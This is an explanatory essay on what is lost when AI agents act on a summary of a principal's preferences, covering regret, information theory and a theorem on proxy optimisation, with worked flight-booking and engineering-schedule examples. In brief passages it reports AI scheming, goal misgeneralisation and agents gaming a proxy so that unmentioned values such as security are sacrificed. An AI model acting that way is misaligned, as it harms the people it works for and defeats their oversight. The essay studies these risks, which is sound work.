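# What is lost when AI agents act on a summary of what people want

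## What a principal wants and what an agent is told

Delegation means giving another party a task and some authority to decide how to do it. Economists call the one who gives the task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) illustrates how common this arrangement is with everyday examples, including shareholders who delegate to a chief executive and online grocery shoppers who let whoever packs the bag choose the apples. Today the agent is often an AI system, typically a large language model with access to tools, that searches, books, buys or writes code for a person or an organisation.

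A principal only ever gives an agent a summary of what she wants, in the form of a prompt, a score, a profile or a short list of rules. The summary is a proxy objective when it is a simpler goal or number that the agent tries to maximise. Machine learning relies on proxy objectives. For example, engineers who want a system to label photographs correctly train it to maximise a formula for how well its guesses match the labels on example photographs. LaCroix points out that this formula only approximates what the engineers want.

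Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, stress that an agent needs discretion to be useful, because people delegate to an agent that knows more, can do more or has more time. Complete orders would remove that discretion, so they would not be the answer even if someone could write them. But when an agent has discretion, a gap in the summary can do damage. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, accordingly treat clear specifications and clarity of intent as parts of delegation, alongside the transfer of authority.

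### Utility and regret

Measuring what a summary loses requires some account of what the principal wanted. Economists start from preferences, a ranking of outcomes, and often express the ranking as a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the person likes better. But Korinek and Balwit note that preferences may be incomplete or circular, and that people balance several values whose weights shift over time, so their behaviour may not fit any utility function. Any figure for the loss therefore rests on the idealisation that the principal has a settled utility function.

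Regret is the utility of the best available action minus the utility of the action taken. *Task-Sufficient Contraction* (2026), a mathematical paper on which information a decision-maker needs to receive, splits loss into the part that remains even with full information and the extra part that comes from choosing a non-optimal action. Better information can reduce only the extra part. A trip from Australia to the United States takes about a day whatever anyone tells the booking agent. That day is a loss to the traveller but not regret, because no faster trip is available.

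That trip comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), in which a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may choose an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out, and the ticket may be nonrefundable. The fares and hours below are illustrative, not taken from the paper. Suppose the traveller values an hour at $20. The full cost of an itinerary is then its fare plus $20 for every hour it takes. The agent's search first returns A, B and C.

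| Itinerary | Fare | Hours | Hours at $20 | Full cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 38 | $760 | $1,660 | $130 |
| B | $1,050 | 24 | $480 | $1,530 | $0 |
| C | $1,900 | 22 | $440 | $2,340 | $810 |
| D (wider search) | $850 | 70 | $1,400 | $2,250 | $720 |

An agent told "cheapest" picks A. The traveller pays $150 less than she would for B but spends 14 more hours in transit. She values those hours at $280, so her regret is $130.

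If the agent searches more widely and finds D, the same instruction leads it to pick D, and the regret rises to $720. B is still on sale, and neither the traveller's preferences nor her wording has changed. The wider search leaves her worse off only because the agent is acting on a summary. An agent that knew the $20 figure would have looked at D and kept B.

The loss from asking for the "cheapest" option also depends on which options are available and how much the traveller values her time. With only A, B and C on offer, a traveller who values her time at less than about $10.70 an hour prefers A, so she loses nothing by the instruction. For the traveller who values her time at $20 an hour, adding "and under 30 hours" would have picked B from all four options.

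### Specification loss

Specification loss is the expected regret of a loyal, competent agent that acts on the summary instead of the full preferences. The name is a working label, not an established term. In symbols, if *U* is the principal's utility, *a\** the best available action and *a(S)* the action such an agent chooses from the summary *S*, then

loss(*S*) = E[*U*(*a\**) − *U*(*a(S)*)],

where E stands for the average over the situations the agent may meet. If half the traveller's searches stop at A, B and C and the other half also turn up D, the loss from "cheapest" is $425 a trip.

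*Delegation without Priors* (2026) models a principal who knows which situations are possible but not how likely each one is. The principal therefore picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest, a criterion that goes back to work by Savage and Milnor in the early 1950s. By that standard "cheapest" scores $720 rather than $425, because only the worst case counts.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, apply the same criterion to single missing facts. They built 43 planning tasks, in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing, where a human or simulated operator knows facts missing from the agent's brief. For each fact, they compare two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without, and find the plan whose worse result across the two is least bad. The remaining loss is the regret of not knowing the fact, which is zero when the same plan is best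 in both versions.

A summary can leave out a good deal without harm, provided the missing information would not have changed the choice. In one task, a sweet-maker's records give an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price cuts the best attainable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend of ingredients stays the same, so an agent that doesn't know the true price can still choose the best blend. An outdated maltose price does change the blend, and results in a regret of 0.093 on a scale where 1 marks an unworkable plan.

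A related term is "agency loss". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) presents it as the AI counterpart of what economists call residual loss, the loss that remains despite monitoring and similar safeguards. The paper lists the loss from a limited view separately within its scheme. Specification loss is narrower than agency loss because it assumes there is nothing about the agent to monitor.

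The definition doesn't specify how the agent reads the summary. An agent that reads "cheapest" literally buys A, while one that takes into account that few people will sit through 14 extra hours to save $150 may buy B, or ask. The loss therefore depends on both the summary and the agent reading it, and much of the disagreement over the size of the loss is about how the agent reads.

### Three other causes of bad outcomes

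An agent that books a traveller a trip with 70 hours in transit may have acted loyally on too little information, but the booking could also have other explanations.

The agent may have aims of its own. LaCroix's grocer wants to get rid of apples that are about to spoil, and a longer shopping list will not change that. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use "misalignment" only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases instilled by training. Such aims can arise even when the instructions are sound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of trained systems that competently pursue an undesired goal despite a correct specification. The goal led to good behaviour in training but bad behaviour in new situations.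 *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats AI agents with diverging goals and private information as a case of agency loss, and tries to explain scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal the principal does not share, in the same terms.

The agent may misread 70 hours as 17, or add up a fare wrongly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues class such errors as mistakes. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. That agent lacks a fact about the line, but it may know that its principal wants the lights on.

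Tang and colleagues separate error from missing information by running the same model twice. When they gave four leading language models every fact at the start, the models' first plans were infeasible on 5 to 28 per cent of tasks. When the models had to ask for the hidden facts, the range was 58 to 98 per cent. The lower range mostly reflects bad planning, and the increase reflects what the models did not know and failed to find out. The increase is not a clean estimate of specification loss, however, because most of the hidden items concern the state of the operation, such as when a vehicle must return, and only 9 per cent change what the plan should aim at.

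A principal may also be unable to observe an agent's actions. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) sets out a classic model in which the principal sees the result but not the effort behind it. In his numerical example, a machine repairer puts in half the effort he would under observation, even with the best contract the owner can write. The model also assumes that the agent finds effort unpleasant, and Holmstrom remarks that if the agent didn't mind effort up to the required level, the ideal outcome would be achievable. Hidden action therefore does harm when the agent's interests already differ from the principal's, and a loyal agent can work unobserved.

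LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that identical interests do not guarantee a good result. His 2022 paper illustrates this with a toy case in which the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. Their aims coincide exactly, but the agent still usually loses. LaCroix concluded from this case and from the economic theory of contracts that principal-agent problems are fundamentally problems of information, which conflicting values only aggravate. That conclusion seems too strong for AI systems, where a badly specified objective can produce the problem by itself, as he concedes in the 2026 paper. That paper puts misspecified objectives on one axis and the principal's ability to observe and verify the system on another. The second axis concerns information the principal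 gets about the agent, while specification loss concerns information passing from the principal to the agent.

We can test whether the summary caused a particular failure by asking whether a loyal, competent agent would have done better had it seen the principal's full preferences. If the agent had the relevant instruction and disregarded it, the summary did not cause the failure.

### Where the information drops out

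Korinek and Balwit describe delegation as three steps. The principal works out the goals behind the actions she would like to see. She then conveys those goals to the agent, and the agent turns the goals it receives back into actions. If every step worked perfectly, the agent's actions would match the ones she wanted.

The first link can fail before anyone writes an instruction. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation. He had not considered this when he chose the goal. The traveller who thinks only about fares when she types her request is in the same position.

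The conveying link fails when the principal knows what she wants but her message doesn't convey it. Tim, on his way out to a party at 11 p.m., tells his phone assistant to "call Jon", meaning his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". The assistant calls his boss instead. Korinek and Balwit observe that a human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour. They were writing in 2022, and people now dispute how far this contrast between human and machine still holds.

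Their chain leaves out storage, which a description of current systems needs to include. Before acting on an instruction, software may file it in a user profile, or may replace a long working history with a short summary to fit the model's input limit, a step engineers call context compaction. Suppose the traveller did write "nothing over 30 hours", which is a side constraint, meaning a standing instruction on how the agent may do the task. If the summary keeps only "book the cheapest flight to Washington", the agent still buys D, even though she identified her goal and conveyed it correctly, and she may never see the summary it acted on.

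The last link is the translation into actions. Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data, but the system picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and still makes biased decisions. Korinek and Balwit classify this as an implementation problem. Deleting a column was arguably also a poor way to convey "no racial bias", and they admit that the stages do not separate cleanly. A failure counts as specification loss if it traces back to something missing from what the agent received.

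*Task-Sufficient Contraction* models a similar sequence, from a full source of information to a shortened representation to an action. Each stage depends only on the one before, so no later stage can restore what an earlier one dropped. But real agents also have general knowledge of what people tend to want, sometimes have a record of the principal's past choices, and can usually ask her.

### What divides the views

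Researchers agree that summaries are incomplete. They part over what summaries drop, whether capable agents fill the gaps, and whether repair is cheap.

Some argue that a short summary can be enough, because most of what it omits is like the syrup price and would not change the decision. Others argue that a strong optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective omits, just as the traveller's hours were lost in the wider search. A related worry from the economics of incentives is that agents rewarded on an incomplete measure shift their effort towards whatever it covers.

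People have always given incomplete instructions, and those who expect little harm say that a capable agent with enough context will interpret "cheapest" as a sensible person would. Pessimists reply that a more capable agent also finds more itineraries like D.

Repairing a summary seems easy if the agent can ask a question, or if the principal can spot a bad choice before the money is spent. It seems much harder if people cannot put their preferences into a usable summary even when they try, a possibility Ellis and Huang tested by comparing written prompts with past choices. If the principal is a group, its members may want different things, so someone has to decide what the summary should say before anyone can ask what it left out.

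## The case that a short summary can be enough

An agent choosing among the four itineraries from Melbourne to Washington needs only a rough idea of how much the traveller values an hour of her time. If she values it at less than about $1.56, her best booking is the 70-hour itinerary D. From there to $10.71 it is A, from $10.71 to $425 it is B, and above $425 it is C. Two yes-or-no answers are enough to place her in one of these four bands, and an agent given only the band makes the same booking as it would with the exact figure.

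People who expect little harm from short summaries build on this point, arguing that most of the detail in a preference is like the sweet-maker's syrup price. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, makes the argument exact by giving the smallest number of bits a summary needs to keep the principal's regret within a chosen limit.

### Bits, rate and distortion

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify one of several possible values, and it falls when some values are much likelier than others. Suppose that 78 per cent of travellers value an hour at $20, 20 per cent at $5, 1 per cent at $1 and 1 per cent at $500 (these shares, like the fares, are invented). If the four values were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits. With these shares it is only 0.88 bits,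 because a guess of $20 is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which a message reduces entropy. If *θ* stands for the principal's preferences and *S* for the summary, then

I(*θ*; *S*) = H(*θ*) − H(*θ* | *S*),

where H(*θ*) is the entropy before the agent reads the summary and H(*θ* | *S*) is the average entropy left afterwards. This is the summary's rate, and it has little to do with length in words. A traveller who writes three polite paragraphs that every other traveller would also have written has conveyed nothing about her own preferences, so the rate is zero.

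Claude Shannon, who founded the field, worked out how far one can compress a message if some loss is acceptable. One first chooses a measure of distortion, *d*, for the harm done when a shortened version *X̂* stands in for the original *X*, and then a tolerance *D*. The rate-distortion function is

R(*D*) = min I(*X*; *X̂*) subject to E[*d*(*X*, *X̂*)] ≤ *D*,

where the minimum runs over every possible way of producing *X̂* from *X*. For a photograph, *d* might be the squared difference in brightness between the original and the copy. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, also give the inverse function, which is the least distortion achievable with a given number of bits. The curve is convex and never rises, so the first bits reduce distortion the most and later ones bring less and less.

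### Regret in place of distortion

A summary of preferences only has to lead to a good action. It doesn't have to resemble the preferences the way a copy of a photograph should resemble the original. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, therefore measure distortion by regret. Their function gives the fewest bits of information a decision-maker needs to come within *D* of the best result on average.

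They explain it with the example of a military outpost close to the fighting. The outpost has weather readings and full transcripts of intercepted enemy messages, and a distant command centre waits to hear from it before issuing orders. Command could in principle tailor its orders to every soldier and piece of equipment, but in practice the outpost need only report what is both surprising and important to a satisfactory decision. It can leave out weather that command would have guessed and surprising intercepts that would not change the orders. The function measures the least the outpost can send without lowering the chance of success by more than *D*.

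The saving is largest when many options are nearly as good as the best one. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, an agent faces a long list of options whose quality varies at random between 0 and 1. Identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits. By their formula, identifying the first option on the list within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits on average, and that figure hardly changes as the list grows.

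Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, calls the resulting quantity the rate-regret function. In the notation used for specification loss, with *A* for the action the agent ends up taking and *ε* for the tolerance, it is

R(*ε*) = min I(*θ*; *A*) subject to E[*U*(*a\**) − *U*(*A*)] ≤ *ε*.

The formula no longer contains the summary itself. Anything in a summary that does not affect the agent's action adds bits without reducing regret, so the most efficient summary is a recommended action. If the tolerance is zero and there is always a single best action, the rate equals the entropy of that action's label. Walsh describes the contribution as interpretive, since the mathematics is standard. Walsh also studies evidence rather than preferences, holding the payoffs fixed and asking how much of a system's rich body of evidence must survive until the system acts.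 Applying the formula to delegation means holding the menu fixed and letting the preferences vary. The algebra stays the same because regret depends only on the unknown quantity and the action.

For the four kinds of traveller, and an agent that knows how common each kind is, the trade-off looks like this.

| What the traveller conveys | Bits | Average regret per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent books B for everyone) | 0 | $19.04 |
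| Whether she values an hour at less than $10 | 0.74 | $1.68 |
| Which of the four values is hers | 0.88 | $0 |

An agent told nothing about what a person wants already does quite well, because B suits most people. Asking one question about a $10 threshold removes more than 90% of the remaining loss.

These fractions of a bit are averages. A single traveller can't send 0.88 of a bit, and a code that gives the most common type the shortest message takes 1.24 bits on average. Shannon's limits assume that the sender encodes very many messages together, but the survey *Information Compression in the AI Era* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that those limits can also be a good approximation for single messages.

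The regret is also an average, so it can hide a bad result for a rare type of traveller. At 0.74 bits, the traveller who values an hour at $500 still loses $150 on every trip. Walsh proves a partial safeguard. If average regret is at most $10, the agent can pass over an itinerary that is at least $100 better than the runner-up on no more than one trip in ten. Mistakes can be more frequent than that only if the rest happen when the top options are closer in value.

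### Grouping preferences by the decision they imply

In engineering, quantisation means replacing a continuous quantity with one of a few values. Ordinary quantisation groups values that are close together, while goal-oriented quantisation groups values for which the best decision is the same, however far apart they are. For the Melbourne traveller, $11 an hour belongs in the same group as $400 an hour, and not with $10.

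Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-Oriented Communications*, designed such groups for a radio transmitter that must choose its power after a short report on the state of the channel. Their method starts with a list of possible decisions and groups the channel states by which decision works best in each. It then updates the list with the decision that does best on average within each group, and repeats both steps. For a single frequency band with *M* power levels, they prove that only *M* − 1 of the *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairwise thresholds matter. The flight example has the same structure, with six pairs of itineraries but only three thresholds.

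How rough the report can be depends on the goal. Zou and colleagues found that a very rough description of the channel was perfectly suited to maximising the total data rate, while energy efficiency was more sensitive to errors.

A large error in a summary can leave a decision unchanged while a smaller one makes it worse. *Goal-oriented compression for L_p-norm-type goal functions* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2024) considers a scheduler that uses a compressed record of a household's other electricity use to decide when to charge an electric car. The best schedule puts the charging into the periods of lowest use and raises them to a common level. Suppose the household already uses 1, 2, 6 and 7 units in four periods, and the car needs 5. The scheduler adds 3 units to the first period and 2 to the second, which brings both to 4. Recording the last period as 5 instead of 7 does not change the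 schedule, but recording the first as 2 instead of 1 makes it worse, although that error is half the size.

For this reason, the standard linear method of compressing such records is not the best one for scheduling, even though it is the best linear method for reconstructing them. Sun and colleagues report a significant improvement on real smart-grid measurements from designing the compression around the schedule.

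All this helps only if the summary separates situations that call for different actions. Walsh gives the example of a system that reduces its evidence to a confidence score. Two situations both score 0.90, but the evidence comes from a clean source in one and a fragile source in the other. Acting at once is worth 0.50 in the clean case and −0.10 in the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 in both. The system should therefore act in the clean case and check in the fragile one, but it can't do so from the score alone because the score is the same in both. If the two cases are equally common, its best policy is always to check, which is worth 0.075 less on average than choosing the better action in each case. A more precise confidence score would not reduce that loss, but one added bit indicating whether the source is clean or fragile would eliminate it.

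### Changes to a utility function that cost nothing

Some information about a utility function never affects which option is best, whatever the menu. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best option unchanged. So the travel agent can count in cents or dollars, and it can leave out a $40 airport tax that every itinerary includes.

A summary that keeps only the ranking of outcomes also discards how much better one is than another. The ranking is still enough to pick the best from any set of certain outcomes, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the principal values three outcomes at 0, 50 and 120, and the agent works with the square roots of those numbers, which keep the order. Given a choice between a certain 50 and an even chance of 0 or 120, she would take the gamble, which is worth 60 on average. The agent values the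 certain outcome at about 7.1 and the gamble at about 5.5, so it declines the gamble.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a wider family of changes to the reward is harmless when a task takes many steps. A designer can assign each state of the task a number, called its potential, and at each step add to the agent's reward the potential of the state it enters minus that of the state it leaves. Over a whole trip, these additions cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states, which are the same for every trip between the same two cities. The additions therefore cannot change which trip is best.

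Whether an omission is harmless depends on what else the summary contains. Suppose Los Angeles has a potential of 10 and every other city has a potential of 0. The agent gains 10 points when the traveller arrives in Los Angeles and loses 10 when she leaves. A summary that keeps the gain but drops the deduction is no longer harmless, because an agent could route her in and out of the city to collect the points repeatedly.

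### What happens as preferences gain dimensions

The traveller's preference was a single number, but most principals care about more than one thing. How short a good summary can be depends largely on how many independent things they care about.

Suppose an agent sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal setting is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, and her regret is the square of the distance between that ideal and the agent's choice. With no message, the agent's best choice is the middle, and the average regret is 1/12. With one bit, the agent learns which half contains the ideal and can choose the middle of that half, which cuts the average regret to 1/48. Each further bit halves the interval again and divides the average regret by four, so almost none is left after ten bits.

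An agent may instead have several independent dials, with their regrets added together and the summary still limited to ten bits in total. The first bit about a dial reduces regret by 1/16 and the second by only 1/64, so it is better to spread the bits across dials. With ten dials, each gets one bit. With a hundred, ten dials get one bit each and the agent leaves the other ninety in the middle.

| Independent dimensions | Regret with no message | Regret with ten bits |
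|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.00000008 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 8.33 | 7.71 |

The ten-bit summary that was nearly perfect for one dial removes 7.5 per cent of the regret for a hundred. Chen and colleagues note that coding several dials jointly is more accurate than coding one number at a time. But no ten-bit code can reduce the regret for a hundred dials by more than about 1.16, so it stays above 7.1.

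One reply is that describing a hundred dimensions takes few bits by a computer's standards. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, study an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of *d* features of its action, with unknown weights. They sort the possible weights into groups such that mistaking one member of a group for another lowers the reward by at most *ε*, and show that (1/*ε* + 1)^*d* groups are enough, whatever the number of actions. If rewards span a range of 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, identifying the right group takes about 3.5 bits per feature, or 35 bits for ten features and 346 for a hundred. Those 346 bits would fit in 44 characters of ordinary computer text. However, people don't write instructions in such efficient codes, and somebody still has to know the hundred weights.

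The other reply is that the dials need not matter equally. Suppose each of the hundred counts a quarter as much as the one before it. The regret with no message is then 0.111. The best way to divide ten bits among separate dials is four on the first, three on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth. This cuts the regret by over 98 per cent, to 0.0017, even though the other ninety-six dials get no bits. Engineers rely on such differences in importance. In the systems Chen and colleagues describe for estimating several quantities with a fixed total number of bits, the best design discards the weak components first and uses the bits for the strong ones.

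So the case for short summaries rests partly on the factual claim that a few considerations account for most of what people would lose. That seems plausible for booking a flight, but it is less obviously true of running a household or maintaining a company's software, where many considerations each matter a moderate amount. The calculation also assumes that every dial has a fixed range. If the agent can push a neglected dial far beyond the range the principal had in mind, a small weight no longer guarantees a small loss.

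### Known and unknown menus

The low bit counts for the traveller depended on knowing the options in advance. One bit can identify the better of two known options, however complicated the reasons for preferring it. A recommended action is not much use if the agent will learn its options only later, because an instruction such as "Book B" fails if B sells out.

A principal wants an agent to book dinner at her favorite of a hundred restaurants. If she knows they all have a table, she can name her favorite in less than 7 bits. But if she doesn't know which ones will have a table, the agent may need her whole ranking. When every order is equally likely, a ranking of ten restaurants takes about 22 bits and a ranking of a hundred takes about 525. If the outcomes are also uncertain, even the ranking isn't enough, as in the gamble between 0 and 120.

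Walsh makes the same point formally. A compression can be adequate for one set of payoffs and fail for another, so to be safe across a family of payoff sets, it must keep every distinction that matters for any of them. Information that would not change today's action may still change a later one if the system keeps a record and draws on it. A user profile is such a record, and trimming it to fit today's task may delete information needed for next month's.

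Unknown menus are much less of a problem when preferences have a simple structure. The traveller could tell her agent that an hour is worth $20 to her. If all values from $0 to $64 are equally likely, stating hers to the nearest dollar takes 6 bits, and the rounding costs her at most 50 cents for every hour by which two itineraries differ. This bound holds for any menu of fares and hours, including flights that no airline has scheduled yet. The same is true of the weighted sums that Dong and Van Roy study. If two sets of weights are close together, acting on one instead of the other loses little on any menu, so a summary of the weights is safe to use on menus nobody has seen. Its length grows with the number of features and does not depend on the number of menus.

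The $20 rule doesn't help with a new feature, such as when a cheap ticket is nonrefundable or a route passes through a country where the traveller would need a visa. A short summary of preferences can therefore be enough for an open-ended range of choices if those choices differ only in ways the summary already covers.

The principal could also avoid the problem by sending a fresh message for each menu. Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi (2022), in *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits*, analyse a similar arrangement, in which a decision-maker sees the visitors to a website and tells a remote controller which advertisement to show each of them. With *K* advertisements, log₂ *K* bits per visitor are always enough to convey the choice. They find that if the channel carries slightly fewer bits, the average regret per round can still shrink towards zero, but if it carries far fewer, total regret grows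 in proportion to the number of rounds. To send a message for each menu, though, a human principal would have to look at every menu, which is much of the work she wanted to delegate.

### The best summary and the one people write

These results all assume the best possible summary of a given length and an agent that knows how to interpret it. The instruction in the flight example was not the best possible summary. If all four kinds of traveller write "cheapest" and the agent takes the word literally, it books D for everyone, and the average regret is $813 a trip. If they had written nothing, an agent that knew the usual mix of travellers would have booked B, at an average regret of $19. Both messages have a rate of zero, so the number of bits doesn't explain the difference. The literal agent does worse because it treats "cheapest" as evidence that hours don't matter, which is false of nearly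 everyone who writes it.

Finding the best summary is a separate task. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, point out that the designer of a learning system usually has to choose what the system should aim to learn, and may choose badly without fully knowing the environment. They give the choice to an algorithm that computes the best trade-off between bits and performance. To use such an algorithm on a principal's preferences, someone would have to supply the preferences she might have, the probability of each, and the regret of every option under each. Engineers can estimate figures like these for a radio channel, but they rarely exist for what a person wants from a trip, let alone from a year of delegated work.

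## The case that omitted goals are sacrificed under strong optimisation

Each of the hundred dials had a fixed range, so an agent that ignored a minor one could do only limited damage. But many things people care about can get far worse than they are now. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that keeps improving an objective that omits some of them. They prove that, under conditions they specify, the principal's welfare eventually falls below any given level.

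Suppose a company has ten days of engineering time a week. It spends *s₁* = 2 days on new features and *s₂* = 2 days on security, and leaves the other six unused. Its utility is ln(*s₁*) + ln(*s₂*), so doubling the time spent on either always adds the same amount, and utility falls without limit as either approaches zero. The manager tells a scheduling agent to maximise *s₁* and does not mention security.

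| Days on features (the proxy) | Days on security | Company's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The agent first moves the idle time into features, which takes nothing from security, and utility doubles. After that, every extra hour on features comes out of security. The ninth day of feature work adds 0.12 to utility, and the lost day of security takes away 0.69. Even so, a manager who reviewed the results at any point before about 9.58 days, which is 96 per cent of the highest possible score, would find the company better off than at the start. Early success is therefore weak evidence of how the optimisation will end. The best split, five days each, gives a utility of 3.22. Regret relative to that split is only 0.45 at eight days of feature work but 5.52 at 9.99, and it keeps growing from there.

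### The theorem and its conditions

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, *L* attributes describe the world, and the principal's utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of the limited resources. Each attribute *i* also has a lowest possible value, *bᵢ*.

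The principal gives the agent a proxy utility function that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The agent then changes the world gradually, through feasible states, so that the proxy comes arbitrarily close to its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if it has none. This is called complete optimisation. The agent has no access to *U* except through the proxy, so it doesn't guess at what the principal left out.

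A preliminary theorem covers a process that settles down in one state. Every unmentioned attribute must then be at its lowest value, because otherwise the agent could lower it a little further and spend the freed resources on something the proxy mentions. That may be tolerable if the lowest value isn't very low. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not tolerable. The following two statements are equivalent:

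- For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every level *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes, and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that, if *bₖ* < *B*, complete optimisation brings the principal's utility down to *u* or lower.

Compact means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*. If the proxy keeps returning to its maximum but never settles near it, the conclusion is slightly weaker, because utility repeatedly drops to *u* or lower but may recover in between. The engineering schedule meets the conditions if we measure each attribute by its logarithm, so that zero days becomes minus infinity and neither attribute has a floor.

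The same scheduling example illustrates the proof. Among all feasible schedules worth at least 0 to the company, the one with the most feature time has about 9.90 days on features and 0.10 on security. Moving a few more minutes from security to features is still feasible and raises the proxy, so the schedule that maximises the proxy must be worth less than 0. An agent that gets close enough to the proxy's maximum must therefore also choose a schedule worth less than 0. The same argument works for −10 or −1,000. Compactness guarantees that a schedule with the most feature time exists at each utility level, and the low floor guarantees that this schedule still has some security time left to cut.

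Naming more attributes does not help much in this model, although each extra bit reduced the expected regret in the example with the hundred dials. Here, a proxy that mentions 99 of 100 attributes gives no protection if the last one can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show which preferences meet the compactness condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from one more unit, divided by how much of the common allowance that unit uses. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, if *U* and *C* are both sums with one term per attribute, and if every unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the allowance. These are ordinary diminishing returns, so the theorem doesn't depend on unusual preferences.

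The paper's example is a content feed whose designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. If the system shifts attention evenly from the last two to the first two, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The early shifts therefore helped, even though the feed started at its limit. If zero is the lowest possible value, the total falls no further, so the example illustrates decline but not unlimited loss.

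### Testing the assumptions

Omitting an attribute is more dangerous when the principal values the attributes as complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other, than when one can make up for the other. If the company cared only about the total *s₁* + *s₂*, ten days of features and none of security would be as good as any other full schedule. Compactness fails in this case, because a very large *s₁* could offset a very negative *s₂*. The logarithmic company, by contrast, treats features and security as complements, because it ranks schedules by the product of the two numbers, which is zero when either number is zero.

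Complements in production can have the opposite effect. Suppose that three days of feature work need one day of security work to keep the systems running. An agent told to maximise feature time now stops at 7.5 days of features and 2.5 of security. The company's utility is 2.93, higher than any in the table. The theorem excludes this case because it requires *C* to rise with every attribute, and here more security makes room for more features. But the agent protects security only as far as features depend on it. If thirty days of features needed just one of security, the agent would stop at 9.68 days of features and 0.32 of security, and utility would be 1.14, lower than at the start.

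Some omitted attributes don't compete for resources. If the security staff cannot write features, the agent gains nothing by cutting their hours, but it also has no reason to avoid cutting them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worst-case agent that makes a tiny gain on a mentioned attribute while destroying a great deal of an unmentioned one, and the proxy doesn't penalise this.

A floor on the omitted attribute also limits the loss. A contract that guarantees half a day of security leaves the company at 9.5 and 0.5 under complete optimisation, with a utility of 1.56, which is well below 3.22 but better than having no agent. So omitting an attribute can cause arbitrarily large losses only if that attribute can become arbitrarily bad. A household budget, a codebase and a person's health probably each contain some attributes like this, but a choice between hotel rooms may not.

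The theorem also concerns an agent that optimises to the end. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier works that propose limiting an agent's optimising power to reduce the harm from a wrong objective. This works well in the engineering example, because any stopping point below 9.58 days beats the original schedule. But the proxy rises steadily past both 8 and 9.58 days, so it can't show where to stop. Someone has to choose the limit by looking at security, which the manager left out. A limit on the agent's effort may also not keep its results the same for long. In the flight search, the traveller lost another $590 merely because the agent looked at more fares.

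### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later, more popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now use Goodhart's law for several kinds of failure, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four categories.

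Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure is partly noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It also seems the easiest kind to manage, since a team that knows how loosely height tracks ability can allow for it.

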